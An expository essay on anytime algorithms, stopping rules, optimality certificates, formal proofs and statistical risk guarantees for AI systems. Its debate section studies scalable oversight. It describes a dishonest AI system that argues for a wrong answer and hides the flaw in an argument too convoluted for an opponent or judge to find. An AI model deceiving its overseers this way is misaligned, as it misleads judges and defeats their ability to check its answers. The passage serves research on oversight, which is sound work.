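This calculation sets the stopping time before the algorithm starts, which works well if every run follows the curve closely. But progress often varies a lot between problems. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) therefore presents a method for checking the answer during the run and deciding each time whether to continue.

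A small example shows how much the checks are worth. A program can run up to three steps, each costing 10 cents. The first step produces a good answer, worth 80 cents, in half of all runs and a poor one, worth 20 cents, in the other half. Each later step has a one-half chance of turning a poor answer into a good one and leaves a good answer unchanged.

If the number of steps is fixed in advance, the average net value is 40 cents for one step, 45 cents for two and 42.5 cents for three. Two steps is therefore the best fixed plan, but half of the runs already have a good answer after the first step and waste the second, while a quarter stop with a poor answer that a third step might have improved.

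Hansen and Zilberstein's method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last decision:

1. If the answer is poor after two steps, stopping nets 20 − 20 = 0 cents. A third step nets 20 cents on average, so the program should continue.
2. If the answer is poor after one step, stopping nets 10 cents. Continuing leads to a good answer with a net value of 60 cents half the time, and otherwise to the situation just valued at 20 cents. The average is 40 cents, so the program should continue here too.
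3. If the answer is good after one step, stopping at once nets 70 cents, and more steps would only add cost.

The whole plan is worth (70 + 40)/2 = 55 cents, 10 cents more than the best fixed plan. It also takes less time, 1.75 steps on average instead of 2.

In general, let U(q, t) be the net value of stopping at time t with an answer of quality q, and P(q′ | q) the probability that one more step turns quality q into q′. The value of being in that situation is

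V(q, t) = max { U(q, t), Σ P(q′ | q) · V(q′, t + 1) },

where the sum runs over all possible qualities q′. A computer can work out every decision in advance, so that the program only has to look up the current quality and time. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the resulting plan is the best possible if the chances of improvement depend only on the current quality and the checks are free. They also give a version for checks that cost something, which chooses how long to run before the next one. In the example, the fixed two-step plan becomes the best again once a check costs more than 7.5 cents.

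A simpler rule is to stop when the next step's expected gain is no greater than its cost. This is optimal if the gains keep shrinking and the cost of each step never falls, as in the 16-second example. It fails when progress comes in bursts. If the next step adds nothing and the one after it adds 30 cents, taking both steps gains 10 cents after 20 cents in costs, but the rule stops the computation before the first. Horvitz and John Breese described an algorithm for Bayesian networks whose results improve little at first and quickly later.

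How much the choice of rule matters depends on the problem. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, tested both kinds of rule on the Lin-Kernighan algorithm with maps of 50 to 90 cities. Rules that looked further ahead lost on average between 1 and 4 percent of the net value, and one-step rules lost between 14 and 57 percent. The experimenters set the penalty for time so that neither stopping at once nor running to the end would be best. With a very small or very large penalty, the choice of rule would matter less.

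### Algorithms that must know their deadline

The knapsack scheme is a contract algorithm, meaning that its time limit must be set before it starts. The user sets the running time by choosing the margin, and an interrupted run leaves only a half-finished table, so the scheme is not an anytime algorithm. Contract algorithms are often easier to build, but they are useless to someone who doesn't know when they will need the answer.

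In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein found a general remedy. The system runs the contract algorithm with a limit of 1 second, then again with 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the result of the last finished run. If the interruption comes after the first run has finished, the last finished run had at least a quarter of the elapsed time.

To prove this, suppose the last finished run took 2ᵏ seconds and the interruption comes at time T. The next run takes 2ᵏ⁺¹ seconds and would end at 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁺¹ = 2ᵏ⁺² − 1 seconds. It hasn't ended yet, so T < 2ᵏ⁺² − 1 < 4 · 2ᵏ. The last finished run was therefore longer than T/4. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends. Just before 63 seconds, for instance, the last finished run is the 16-second one, and a moment later it is the 32-second one.

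Growth factors other than 2 do worse. If each run is a times as long as the one before, the elapsed time can be up to a²/(a − 1) times the length of the last finished run (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020, *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*). This ratio is smallest at a = 2, where it is 4, and it is 4.5 at both a = 1.5 and a = 3.

No irregular schedule can beat a quarter either. A run that is no longer than an earlier one only wastes time, so we can assume that the lengths increase. Let Sᵢ be the total length of the first i runs, and suppose that the last finished run always had at least T/r seconds. Just before run i + 1 ends, T is almost Sᵢ₊₁ and the last finished run had Sᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁ seconds, so

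Sᵢ₊₁ ≤ r(Sᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁).

Write gᵢ for the growth factor Sᵢ₊₁/Sᵢ. Dividing by Sᵢ gives gᵢ ≤ r(1 − 1/gᵢ₋₁), and therefore

gᵢ₋₁ − gᵢ ≥ gᵢ₋₁ + r/gᵢ₋₁ − r ≥ 2√r − r.

The last step holds because x + r/x is never less than 2√r for positive x. If r were below 4, then 2√r − r would be positive, and the growth factor would fall by at least that amount with every run. It would eventually drop below 1, which is impossible because the total length can't shrink, so r is at least 4.

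The quarter is a fraction of the computing time, and its effect on quality depends on the algorithm. If someone interrupts the knapsack scheme after 50 million steps, the last finished run may have had only 12.5 million, which guarantees a margin of 8 percent instead of the 2 percent from a full 50 million. On the curve from the earlier example, expected quality is 98 percent after 40 seconds but only 63 percent after 10. A processor four times as fast makes up for the loss.

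The system can also use a forecast of when it will be interrupted. It can scale all the runs so that one ends exactly at the forecast time, having used half of the elapsed time. If the forecast is wrong, the guarantee of a quarter still holds. But *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that an arbitrarily small error can bring the share back down to about a quarter, because the interruption may come just before the long run ends. A more cautious schedule ends the run 10 percent early, which lowers the share to 45 percent if the forecast is correct. If the system has a probability distribution for the interruption time instead of a single forecast, it can choose a doubling schedule whose last finished run has an expected length of about 36 percent of the expected elapsed time.

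### Dividing time among components

Many question-answering systems consist of several parts, such as a search for documents followed by a program that writes the answer. Each part has its own performance profile, and the designer has to divide the budget among them. Zilberstein solved a simple case with two components in sequence, whose qualities after t seconds are 1 − e^(−at) and 1 − e^(−bt). If the quality of the final result is the sum of the two, the first component should get

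(ln a − ln b + bT) / (a + b)

seconds of a total budget T. At this point an extra second would add equally much to either component.

Suppose that the search improves quickly, with a = 0.5, and the writing slowly, with b = 0.1. With a budget of 20 seconds, the search should get about 6 and the writing about 14. With a budget of 3 seconds, the formula gives the search more than the whole budget, so the writing gets nothing. This happens because the formula adds the two qualities, so the search counts in full even if its results are never written up. If the final quality is the product of the two, the best division of 3 seconds is about 1.3 for the search and 1.7 for the writing, while the best division of 20 seconds is almost the same as before.

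The quality of a component's output generally depends on the quality of its input as well as the time it is given. Zilberstein calls the resulting family of curves a conditional performance profile. Finding the best way to divide time among an arbitrary network of components is NP-hard. It becomes easy if every component passes its output to only one other, no component has more than a few inputs, and better input always improves the output. The designer can then combine the profiles one component at a time, and the work grows in proportion to the number of components. A search that feeds both a summary and a fact-checker breaks the first condition, because both depend on a search that the system runs only once.

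### The best program for a given machine

Stopping rules make the best use of one algorithm, but a different program might use the same machine better. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality as a standard for the whole program. A program is bounded optimal for a given machine and set of environments if no other program that can run on that machine achieves a higher expected value in those environments.

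The older standard of perfect rationality requires the best action at every moment, as if thinking took no time. No chess computer can meet it, because a program that searches every game to the end will lose on time. Bounded optimality requires only the best program that the machine can run, so it is achievable by definition. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score against a given group of opponents under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian admitted that they couldn't say which.

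The best program can be identified in simple cases. For example, a machine might have three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 6 seconds, the best program just runs the 5-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, no program does better than running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one. This program has no answer for the first 2 seconds, an answer of quality 0.2 for the next 5, and one of quality 0.5 after that, so its expected quality is 0.25.

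That is the best any program built from these procedures can do, but it is little more than a third of the 0.7 that the slowest procedure would give with enough time. A bounded-optimal program can therefore give answers that are far from optimal. Conversely, a route planner whose tours are always within 3 percent of the shortest is not bounded optimal if time matters and another program finds equally good routes in a tenth of the time. The guarantee also depends on the environment, so a different program may become the best if deadlines start to arrive earlier.

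Russell and Subramanian reduced this dependence with the doubling schedule. Their universal program runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in turn. On a machine four times as fast, its answer at every moment is at least as good as that of the best program for any particular pattern of deadlines. It still needs a signal to stop or a target quality to reach.

### When nobody can see the quality

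Monitoring depends on knowing how good the current answer is, but small errors in that estimate do limited damage. Russell and Subramanian consider a system that learns its procedures and their qualities from examples. If each procedure is within 2 percentage points of the best one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within 3 points of the truth, the resulting program falls at most 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 points short of the best program. This bound requires a way to get such estimates.

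Even in route planning, the gap between the current tour and the shortest one is unknown during the run, so Hansen and Zilberstein suggest using a proven bound on the error where one exists, such as the gap to the Held-Karp bound. Performance profiles are also slow to build. Svegliato and colleagues note that developers often have to solve more than a thousand sample problems to completion, and start again whenever the algorithm changes. Their alternative fits a curve to the progress of the current run and uses it to predict later progress. With look-ahead rules, this method lost 1.1 to 1.6 percent of the net value on the route problems, against 1.8 to 3.7 percent for stored profiles. The method still needs a quality score for each intermediate answer.

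A language model's answer to a factual question comes with no score of this kind. The probability that the answer is correct can take the place of quality, and operators can estimate it from sample questions with known answers. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show that a stopping rule needs two such probabilities. For a reasoning model in the middle of its work, the value of continuing is

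P(final answer correct) − P(current answer correct) − price per token × expected further tokens.

Many proposed stopping rules estimate only the probability that a run will end with a correct answer. Suppose that two runs both have a 50 percent chance of doing so, but the current answer has a 75 percent chance of being correct in the first run and a 25 percent chance in the second. Even if tokens are free, the operator should stop the first run and continue the second. Waiting for the forecast chance of a correct final answer to fall doesn't help. An accurate forecast already accounts for everything that may happen later, so its next change is unpredictable whether further reasoning helps or hurts.

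Looking only at the current answer can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues took 90 points at which a small reasoning model had a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and inserted a false correction into its reasoning. The model's answer was correct in only 32 percent of cases when they forced it to answer immediately, but in 94 percent when they let it continue, almost the same as without the false correction.

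Zhou and colleagues also estimated the most accuracy that better stopping could add. On two small models, a rule with access to the correct answers raised accuracy by 1.8 and 2.5 percentage points and saved 39 percent of the tokens. None of the practical rules they tried raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports large gains from optimal stopping. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, because Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics, while many of the correct answers lost in the other study were lost when models reinterpreted an image.

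Developers often draw a reasoning model's performance profile by averaging, at each budget, over only the runs that haven't finished. Easy questions finish early, so the remaining ones are harder and the average can fall even if no answer gets worse. Zhou and colleagues found such a drop in most of their configurations, but when they followed the same runs from one budget to the next, the answers stayed as good or improved.

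Reasoning models only partly fit the distinction between anytime and contract algorithms. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, cut off models at different points and found that later interruptions mostly gave more accurate answers, as with an anytime algorithm. But on hard problems, models that had to stop reasoning early often went on reasoning inside the answer, which became up to ten times as long as usual, so ending the reasoning phase doesn't guarantee a fast reply. When asked to hurry on hard problems, some models gave up reasoning almost at once, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percent.

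The doubling schedule works with any model that keeps to a token limit, because the proof depends only on the lengths of the runs. An operator could allow 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, then 4,000, and the last finished run would always have had at least a quarter of the tokens used so far. When the task is to find a route, the system can compare the results and keep the shortest. The schedule has no such measure for answers to a question, so it returns the latest one. If the 2,000-token run answers "Canberra" and the 4,000-token run answers "Sydney", it returns "Sydney", even if "Canberra" is correct.

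## Certificates that show how good a single answer is

A certificate is extra output that lets a checker confirm the quality of one answer with far less work than it takes to find that answer. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole proved that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is not a prime number by writing out the product 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said finding the two factors took him three years of Sundays. Anyone can check the product in a few minutes without trusting Cole or knowing his method.

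A certificate for a round trip is a proof that every possible round trip through the same stops has at least a certain length. One simple kind uses circles centered on the stops, drawn so that no two overlap. Every round trip has to go from the edge of each circle to the stop at its center and back out, so its length is at least twice the sum of the radii. If the radii add up to 485 km, no round trip is shorter than 970 km, and one of 1,000 km is at most 3.1 percent longer than the shortest.

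### The shortest tour of Sweden

In July 2001 researchers set up a map of 24,978 places in Sweden as a test for route-finding programs. The University of Waterloo's *Sweden Computation Log* records every improvement in the best tour and in the lower bound. The main stages were:

| Date | Best tour | Lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2001 | 855,683 | 855,331 | 0.041% |
| 18 March 2003 | 855,597 | 855,331 | 0.031% |
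| 24 March 2003 | 855,597 | 855,493 | 0.012% |
| June 2003 | 855,597 | 855,528 | 0.008% |
| May 2004 | 855,597 | 855,597 | 0 |

The final tour is about 72,500 km long, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal Tour of Sweden*, so one unit is about 85 metres.

The August 2001 tour took about five days of processor time and was 86 units, or 7 km, longer than the shortest. Nobody could know then that the gap was this small, because the bound allowed for an error four times as large. Keld Helsgaun found the shortest tour, 855,597 units long, in March 2003 with LKH, a version of the Lin-Kernighan algorithm. Proving that no shorter tour exists took another 14 months.

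To get a bound, the researchers started from a looser version of the problem that allows fractions of a link. They then looked for cutting planes, which are rules that every real tour obeys but the current fractional solution breaks. Adding cutting planes and solving again raised the bound to 855,391. When this stopped helping much, they split the problem into cases, such as tours that use a certain link and tours that don't, and bounded each case separately. They did this five times, each time starting with the cutting planes found in earlier runs. The last run went through 167,263 subproblems and finished in January 2004, according to the University of Waterloo. A single invalid cutting plane could exclude a shorter tour and make the bound false, so the team then checked all 14,827,429 of them, finishing in May.

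The whole computation took about 85 processor-years on 96 two-processor machines, using their idle time. Raising the bound by the last two units, about 170 metres of road, took roughly eight of those processor-years. The University of Waterloo's *Finding the Sweden Tour* reports that the team wouldn't have attempted this last stage if they hadn't already known a tour of length 855,597.

Finding a very good answer is often much faster than proving how good it is. In December 2024 Helsgaun received a map of 81,998 bars in South Korea and found the shortest tour by the next day. The proof that it was the shortest followed in 2025 and took very roughly 44 processor-years of computation, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. For a world map of 1,904,711 places, no tour has yet been proved the shortest. Yuichi Nagata shortened the best known tour by 44 metres in October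 2025. It is still about 3,500 km longer than the best lower bound, which dates from 2007 (the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*), so it is at most 0.0471 percent longer than the shortest possible tour. Nobody knows how much of the 3,500 km could be removed by finding a shorter tour and how much only by proving a higher bound.

### Branch and bound on four passages

Splitting a problem into cases and bounding each one is called branch and bound. It also works when the aim is the highest total instead of the shortest length, except that the bound then lies above the answer and comes down. Suppose the system from the knapsack example has only four passages to choose from, again with a limit of 8,000 tokens:

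| Passage | Tokens | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 50 |
| B | 4,000 | 36 |
| C | 4,000 | 34 |
| D | 2,000 | 12 |

The looser version of this problem allows part of a passage to count for the same part of its score. Its best solution takes the passages with the most points per token first: all of A and three quarters of B, for 50 + 27 = 77 points. No real selection can score more. To get a first answer, the system goes through the passages in the same order and takes each one that still fits whole. This gives A and D, with 62 points. Then it starts splitting:

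1. It splits on B, the passage it had to cut. With B, the looser problem allows B and four fifths of A, or 76 points, and the whole passages that fit are B and C, with 70. Without B, the bound is 75.5, from A and three quarters of C.
2. It splits the case with B on A. The two don't fit together. Without A, B and C fill the space exactly, so 70 is the most this case can give.
3. It splits the case without B on C. With C, the bound is 74. Without C, only A and D remain, and their 62 points can't beat 70.
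4. It splits the last open case, with C but without B, on A. A and C don't fit together, and C and D score only 46. No case is left, so 70 is the best possible total.

| After step | Best answer | Bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 62 | 77 | 19.5% |
| 1 | 70 | 76 | 7.9% |
| 2 | 70 | 75.5 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 70 | 74 | 5.4% |
| 4 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

If the time limit arrives after step 1, the solver returns passages B and C, a total of 70, a bound of 76 and an optimality gap of 7.9 percent. The user then knows that the selection achieves at least 92 percent of the best total. It is in fact the best one, and the remaining three steps only prove this. An operator who would accept any gap below 6 percent could also tell the solver to stop after step 3. (Some solvers divide the difference by the answer in hand instead of the bound, which would make the gap at the start 24 percent, so gaps from different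 programs aren't always comparable.)

The certificate for the bound of 77 is a single rate, 9 points per thousand tokens, and checking it doesn't require solving the selection problem. At that rate, the space used by any selection that fits is worth at most 8 × 9 = 72 points. Passage A is worth 5 points more than the space it takes up, and no other passage is worth more than its space. So no selection that fits can score more than 72 + 5 = 77.

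Checking a proof that 70 is the best total takes more work, because the checker has to go through all five final cases. The Swedish proof has about 84,000 such cases. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with each additional passage or link, and most experts believe that some maps have no short proof of optimality. A solver may therefore reach its time limit with a large gap, or without any answer that satisfies the rules.

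### Paths within a known multiple of the cheapest

Robots and computer games often plan their paths with A*, a search method from 1968. For each place it has reached, A* adds g, the length of the best path there so far, to h, an estimate of the remaining distance that must never be too high, such as the straight-line distance. It always continues from the place with the lowest g + h. In 1970 Ira Pohl proposed weighted A*, which uses g + w·h, with w greater than 1. This favours places that seem close to the goal, so the search usually reaches it sooner, and the path is at most w times as long as the shortest one.

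To see why, let C be the length of the shortest path. If the program revisits places when it finds a shorter way to them, then until the search ends, some place on that path is waiting to be explored with the lowest possible g. Since h is never too high, g + h is at most C there, and g + w·h is at most wC. At the goal h is zero, so the goal's value is the length of the path found. The program returns that path only when its length is no greater than the value of every waiting place, so the length is at most wC.

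Suppose a robot can go around a building to the north, taking 4 minutes to reach the first corner and 6 more to reach the goal, or to the south, taking 8 minutes and then 3. Its estimates are exact. With w = 2, the northern corner has a value of 4 + 12 = 16 and the southern one 8 + 6 = 14, so the search continues south and returns an 11-minute path. The factor of 2 alone guarantees only that the best path takes at least 5.5 minutes. But the lowest g + h among the waiting places is also a lower bound on the best path's time, here 10 minutes, so the returned path is at most 10 percent too long.

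Anytime Repairing A*, which Maxim Likhachev, Geoff Gordon and Sebastian Thrun published in 2003, starts with a large w to find a path quickly. It then lowers w in rounds, reusing the costs it has already computed. When time runs out, it returns its latest path with the better of the two guarantees, w or the ratio of the path's cost to the lower bound. In the example, a second round with w = 1 would find the 10-minute path and prove it the fastest. These guarantees hold only if h never overestimates. If a developer replaces the straight-line distance with a neural network's estimate, a single overestimate can make the guarantee false.

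### Proofs that a computer can check

Lower bounds and gaps only work for answers with a numerical value. If the answer is true or false, a certificate has to be a full proof. In Lean, the language used for the computer check of the Unique Games proof, someone writes the claim and every step of its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Checking takes little computation because the kernel doesn't have to search for a proof. The amount of work depends on the finished proof, not on how many attempts failed before it.

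These proofs can be too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a 13-million-line proof that the company's AI model Claude wrote in 11 days. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help in about 17 million lines. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

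The kernel is a program too and can have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one that briefly made the kernel accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, in the summer of 2026. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages because the same bug is unlikely to occur in every version.

If the system runs out of time partway through one of these proofs, the unfinished proof usually certifies nothing about the claim, whereas a route solver stopped early still has a tour and a gap. The system can then decline to answer or answer without a certificate. Failing to find a proof in an hour doesn't show that the claim is false.

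### What the proof is about

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to make sure that the statement is the one they wanted. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting program works and writes the requirement "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list would meet this requirement, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

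Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run code on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, confirmed the proofs.

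EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions under which the proofs hold. Each proof concerns a program that does one thing at a time, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. It covers only the code that the test reaches. An image library could pass and still show the wrong picture, because the proof rules out only crashes. The same library might also fail on a different processor or when several parts of a program use it at once.

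Writing the statement can take more human work than writing the proof. When the company Succinct had Claude formalise a cryptographic protocol, people had to check the definitions and theorem statements line by line against the original paper. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes this as the main human bottleneck. Verified systems can also have gaps outside the proofs. Cody Gunton reviewed a Lean verification of core parts of Succinct's SP1 Hypercube, which produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. The verification established strong security properties for some parts, but reviewers later found previously unknown gaps. More generally, the reporter Cade Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

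A certificate can also show where an answer came from. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a specific language model generated a specific reply. A customer can use it to check that a provider hasn't switched to a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds for a model with 400 billion parameters. Producing the proof takes about 72 times the normal cost per graphics processor. The proof doesn't show that the reply is correct, so it would still be valid if the model replied that the capital of Australia is Sydney.

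### A judge who can ask questions

Some claims are easier to check by questioning the person who makes them. Suppose an expert says that two red wines are different, but a judge can't taste any difference. The judge secretly flips a coin to choose which wine to pour, then asks the expert which it is. If the wines are the same, the expert can only guess, and would get 20 answers in a row right about once in a million attempts.

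In an interactive proof, a judge with little computing power puts unpredictable questions to a much stronger answerer. Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that a polynomial-time judge can check any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. The answerer in his theorem may need unlimited computing power. Later researchers developed doubly-efficient proofs, where the answerer also needs only polynomial time and the judge's time grows in proportion to the size of the input.

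These methods require an exact definition of every step, so they can't include steps that depend on a person's opinion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that Shamir's theorem becomes false if the computation can consult a black box, something that answers questions without revealing how. The paper treats human judgement as a black box and gets around the problem by having two AI systems compete. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed this kind of debate in 2018, but in their version the honest side might need unlimited computing power.

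For example, a company might use the simplest form of the new method to learn how many of its 10,000 customer letters are complaints, when only a person can decide what counts as one.

1. System A writes one line per letter, with its verdict and the running total. The last line gives a total of 312.
2. System B names one line that it considers wrong.
3. A human judge reads that letter, and a simple program checks the addition on that line.
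4. A wins if the line is right, and B wins if it is wrong.

If A's lines are all correct, no objection can succeed. If the total is wrong, at least one line is wrong, and B can find it by doing the count itself. The judge reads one letter instead of 10,000. Without B, a judge who checked 100 random lines would find a single wrong line only 1 percent of the time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for any polynomial-time computation with such judgements. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest system needs on the order of T log T steps to win, and the number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. The dishonest system may have unlimited computing power. The theorem has several conditions:

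- A person with enough time could settle the question by judging a written argument step by step.
- Both systems can accurately predict how people would judge each step.
- The judge's answers count as correct by definition.
- The honest side actually plays to win. If A gives a wrong total and B deliberately objects to a correct line, the judge accepts the wrong total.

People don't always agree on what a complaint is, so a second version of the theorem treats each judgement as a probability. It also requires the result to be stable, meaning that a small change in how people judge single steps changes the final verdict only slightly. The main theorem of this version has a machine-checked proof in Lean, which confirms that the conclusion follows from the conditions. Whether people and AI systems meet those conditions is an empirical question.

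Many questions in ordinary language don't meet them. Whether a lease is fair to the tenant may depend on how ten clauses work together, and nobody has a list of steps that would settle it. If the clause at issue contains a legal trap that the judge misses, the judge's mistake counts as the truth. Translating the question into steps is also a kind of specification, and it can leave things out, as the sorting requirement did.

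Another difficulty arises when A can choose its own argument instead of following a fixed procedure. In the letters example, B can always repeat the count. But a dishonest system might present a long argument whose flaw is so hard to find that B can't point to the faulty step, even though B knows the conclusion is wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and studies methods that need only one answerer and no opponent.

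Experiments on ordinary text have been encouraging but don't come close to a guarantee. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models debate questions about long stories while the judge saw only short quotations from the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate.

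## Statistical guarantees based on sample questions

For most questions in ordinary language, nobody can prove a bound in advance or attach a certificate to the answer. But an operator can test the system on sample questions with known answers and use the results to calculate how often the system is likely to be wrong on similar questions.

### Estimates from part of the data

Database researchers had already used samples to trade accuracy for time. *BlinkDB* (Agarwal, Panda and colleagues, 2012) describes a database system whose users can set either a margin of error or a time limit. An analyst at a video site might ask how many sessions included a western, within 10 percent and with 95 percent confidence, or ask for the best estimate available in 5 seconds, which comes with its own margin of error. On a 17-terabyte table spread over 100 machines, BlinkDB answered a wide range of queries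 in under 2 seconds with errors of 2 to 10 percent. Hive, a standard system that reads the whole table, took more than 100 times as long.

BlinkDB stores random samples of a table in several sizes. It first runs a new query on a small sample to measure how many rows match and how long the query takes, then uses the results to calculate which sample will meet the user's limit. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of matching rows in the sample. When matching rows are rare, the 95 percent margin for a count is about 1.96/√n, so a 10 percent margin requires 384 matching rows and a 1 percent margin requires about 38,400. If one row in a thousand matches, the sample needs 384,000 rows for the 10 percent margin, whether the table has a billion rows or a trillion.

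A random sample may contain few or no rows from a small group, so BlinkDB also keeps samples that limit the number of rows from common groups and include all rows from rare ones. It records the sampling rate for each group and corrects the totals accordingly.

In tests with requested margins from 2 to 32 percent, the measured error was almost always within the margin. But the 95 percent confidence refers to repeated draws of the sample, and BlinkDB uses the same stored samples for many queries. If a sample misrepresents the rows that a query needs, the error exceeds the margin every time someone runs that query. Drawing a fresh sample for each query would solve this but take too long, so BlinkDB replaces its samples in the background when the machines are idle.

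Newer systems use a similar approach for questions that only a language model can answer. LOTUS, which Liana Patel and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley introduced in 2024, lets users filter a table with a sentence such as "the review complains about late delivery". A small model scores every row, and a large model checks only the rows whose scores fall between two cut-offs. LOTUS sets the cut-offs using a sample of rows so that, with a chosen probability, the result contains, for example, at least 90 percent of the rows that the large model would have picked.

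### Choosing between a fast model and a slow one

*PAC Reasoning* (2025) applies this division of labour to single questions. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from the theory of machine learning. The system combines a slow reasoning model with a fast model that answers directly, and it works as follows:

1. The fast model answers every question, and the system gives the answer an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. One such score is 1 minus the average probability that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote.
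2. On the calibration set, the slow model answers as well, and the system records how much worse the fast answer is. (To save money, it can run the slow model on a random half of its draws and count those results double.)
3. The operator fixes a list of thresholds in advance. For each one, the system calculates an upper confidence bound on the average loss that would result from using the fast answer whenever its score is below the threshold.
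4. The system tests the thresholds from the lowest upwards and stops at the first one whose bound exceeds the risk target. It adopts the threshold before that. If even the lowest one fails, the slow model answers everything.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 calibration questions and a risk target of 3 percent. A question counts as lost if the slow model answers it correctly and the fast answer used in its place is wrong. The results might look like this:

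| Use the fast answer if its score is below | Questions lost | Exact 95% bound | Hoeffding 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| 0.4 | 41 | 5.3% | 8.0% |

The system adopts 0.3 when it uses the exact bound. This bound comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of losses. If the true loss rate were 2.9 percent, 20 or fewer losses in 1,000 questions would occur only 5 percent of the time, and less often at higher rates.

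Hoeffding's inequality is a simpler formula, which gives

20/1,000 + √(ln 20 / (2 × 1,000)) = 2.0% + 3.9% = 5.9%.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any losses between 0 and 1, so it must allow for the widest possible spread of results, which occurs when half of the questions are lost. At a loss rate of 2 percent the spread is much smaller, and the exact calculation takes this into account. With 1,000 questions, Hoeffding's margin alone is 3.9 percentage points, so the operator in the example couldn't meet the 3 percent target even with no losses. Meeting it would take 1,665 questions without a loss, compared with 99 for the exact method. However, the exact method requires that each question is either lost or not, while Hoeffding's inequality also works for partial losses.

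### Why the order of the tests matters

Let ε be the risk target, 1 − α the required confidence, û the chosen threshold and R(û) its average loss over all future questions. The theorem in *PAC Reasoning* is that

P(R(û) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α.

A higher threshold sends more questions to the fast model, so the true average loss can only stay the same or rise. The system can't adopt any unsafe threshold without first passing the test at the lowest unsafe one. With 95 percent bounds, the probability of passing that test is at most 5 percent, however many thresholds are on the list. By contrast, if an operator tested 100 unsafe settings independently, and each had a 5 percent chance of passing, at least one would pass 99.4 percent of the time.

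Testing in a fixed order is part of Learn-then-Test, a general method by the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues. The method starts from the assumption that every setting is unsafe and accepts a setting only if the calibration results would be very unlikely under that assumption.

The theorem requires that the calibration questions come from the same source as the later ones, and that nobody changes the models, the score or the list of thresholds after seeing the calibration results. It also assumes that the bound at each threshold is valid. The experiments used a normal approximation, which is less reliable for small calibration sets. The probability refers to the choice of calibration questions, as with BlinkDB's samples. An operator with an unlucky calibration set will exceed the target for as long as the threshold stays in use.

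On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests, the risk target was 0.08 and the measured loss was about 0.06. The slow model answered about 20 percent of the requests, and the system saved slightly over 40 percent of the tokens. The loss measures how much the fast and slow answers differ in meaning, so a loss of 0.06 doesn't mean that 6 percent of the answers were wrong. Another model calculates this difference by turning both texts into lists of numbers. Two answers that differ only in the word "not" can have a low loss.

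The results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, are easier to interpret because every problem has a correct answer. With a target loss of 3 percent, the system lost 2.1 percent on average and saved 38 percent of the tokens. When the experimenters chose the threshold by the plain average, without a confidence bound, the system saved 62 percent but lost 3.5 percent. The bound's safety margin therefore reduced the savings by 24 percentage points. The loss had a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points across the 100 repetitions, so some runs probably exceeded 3 percent on their test questions.

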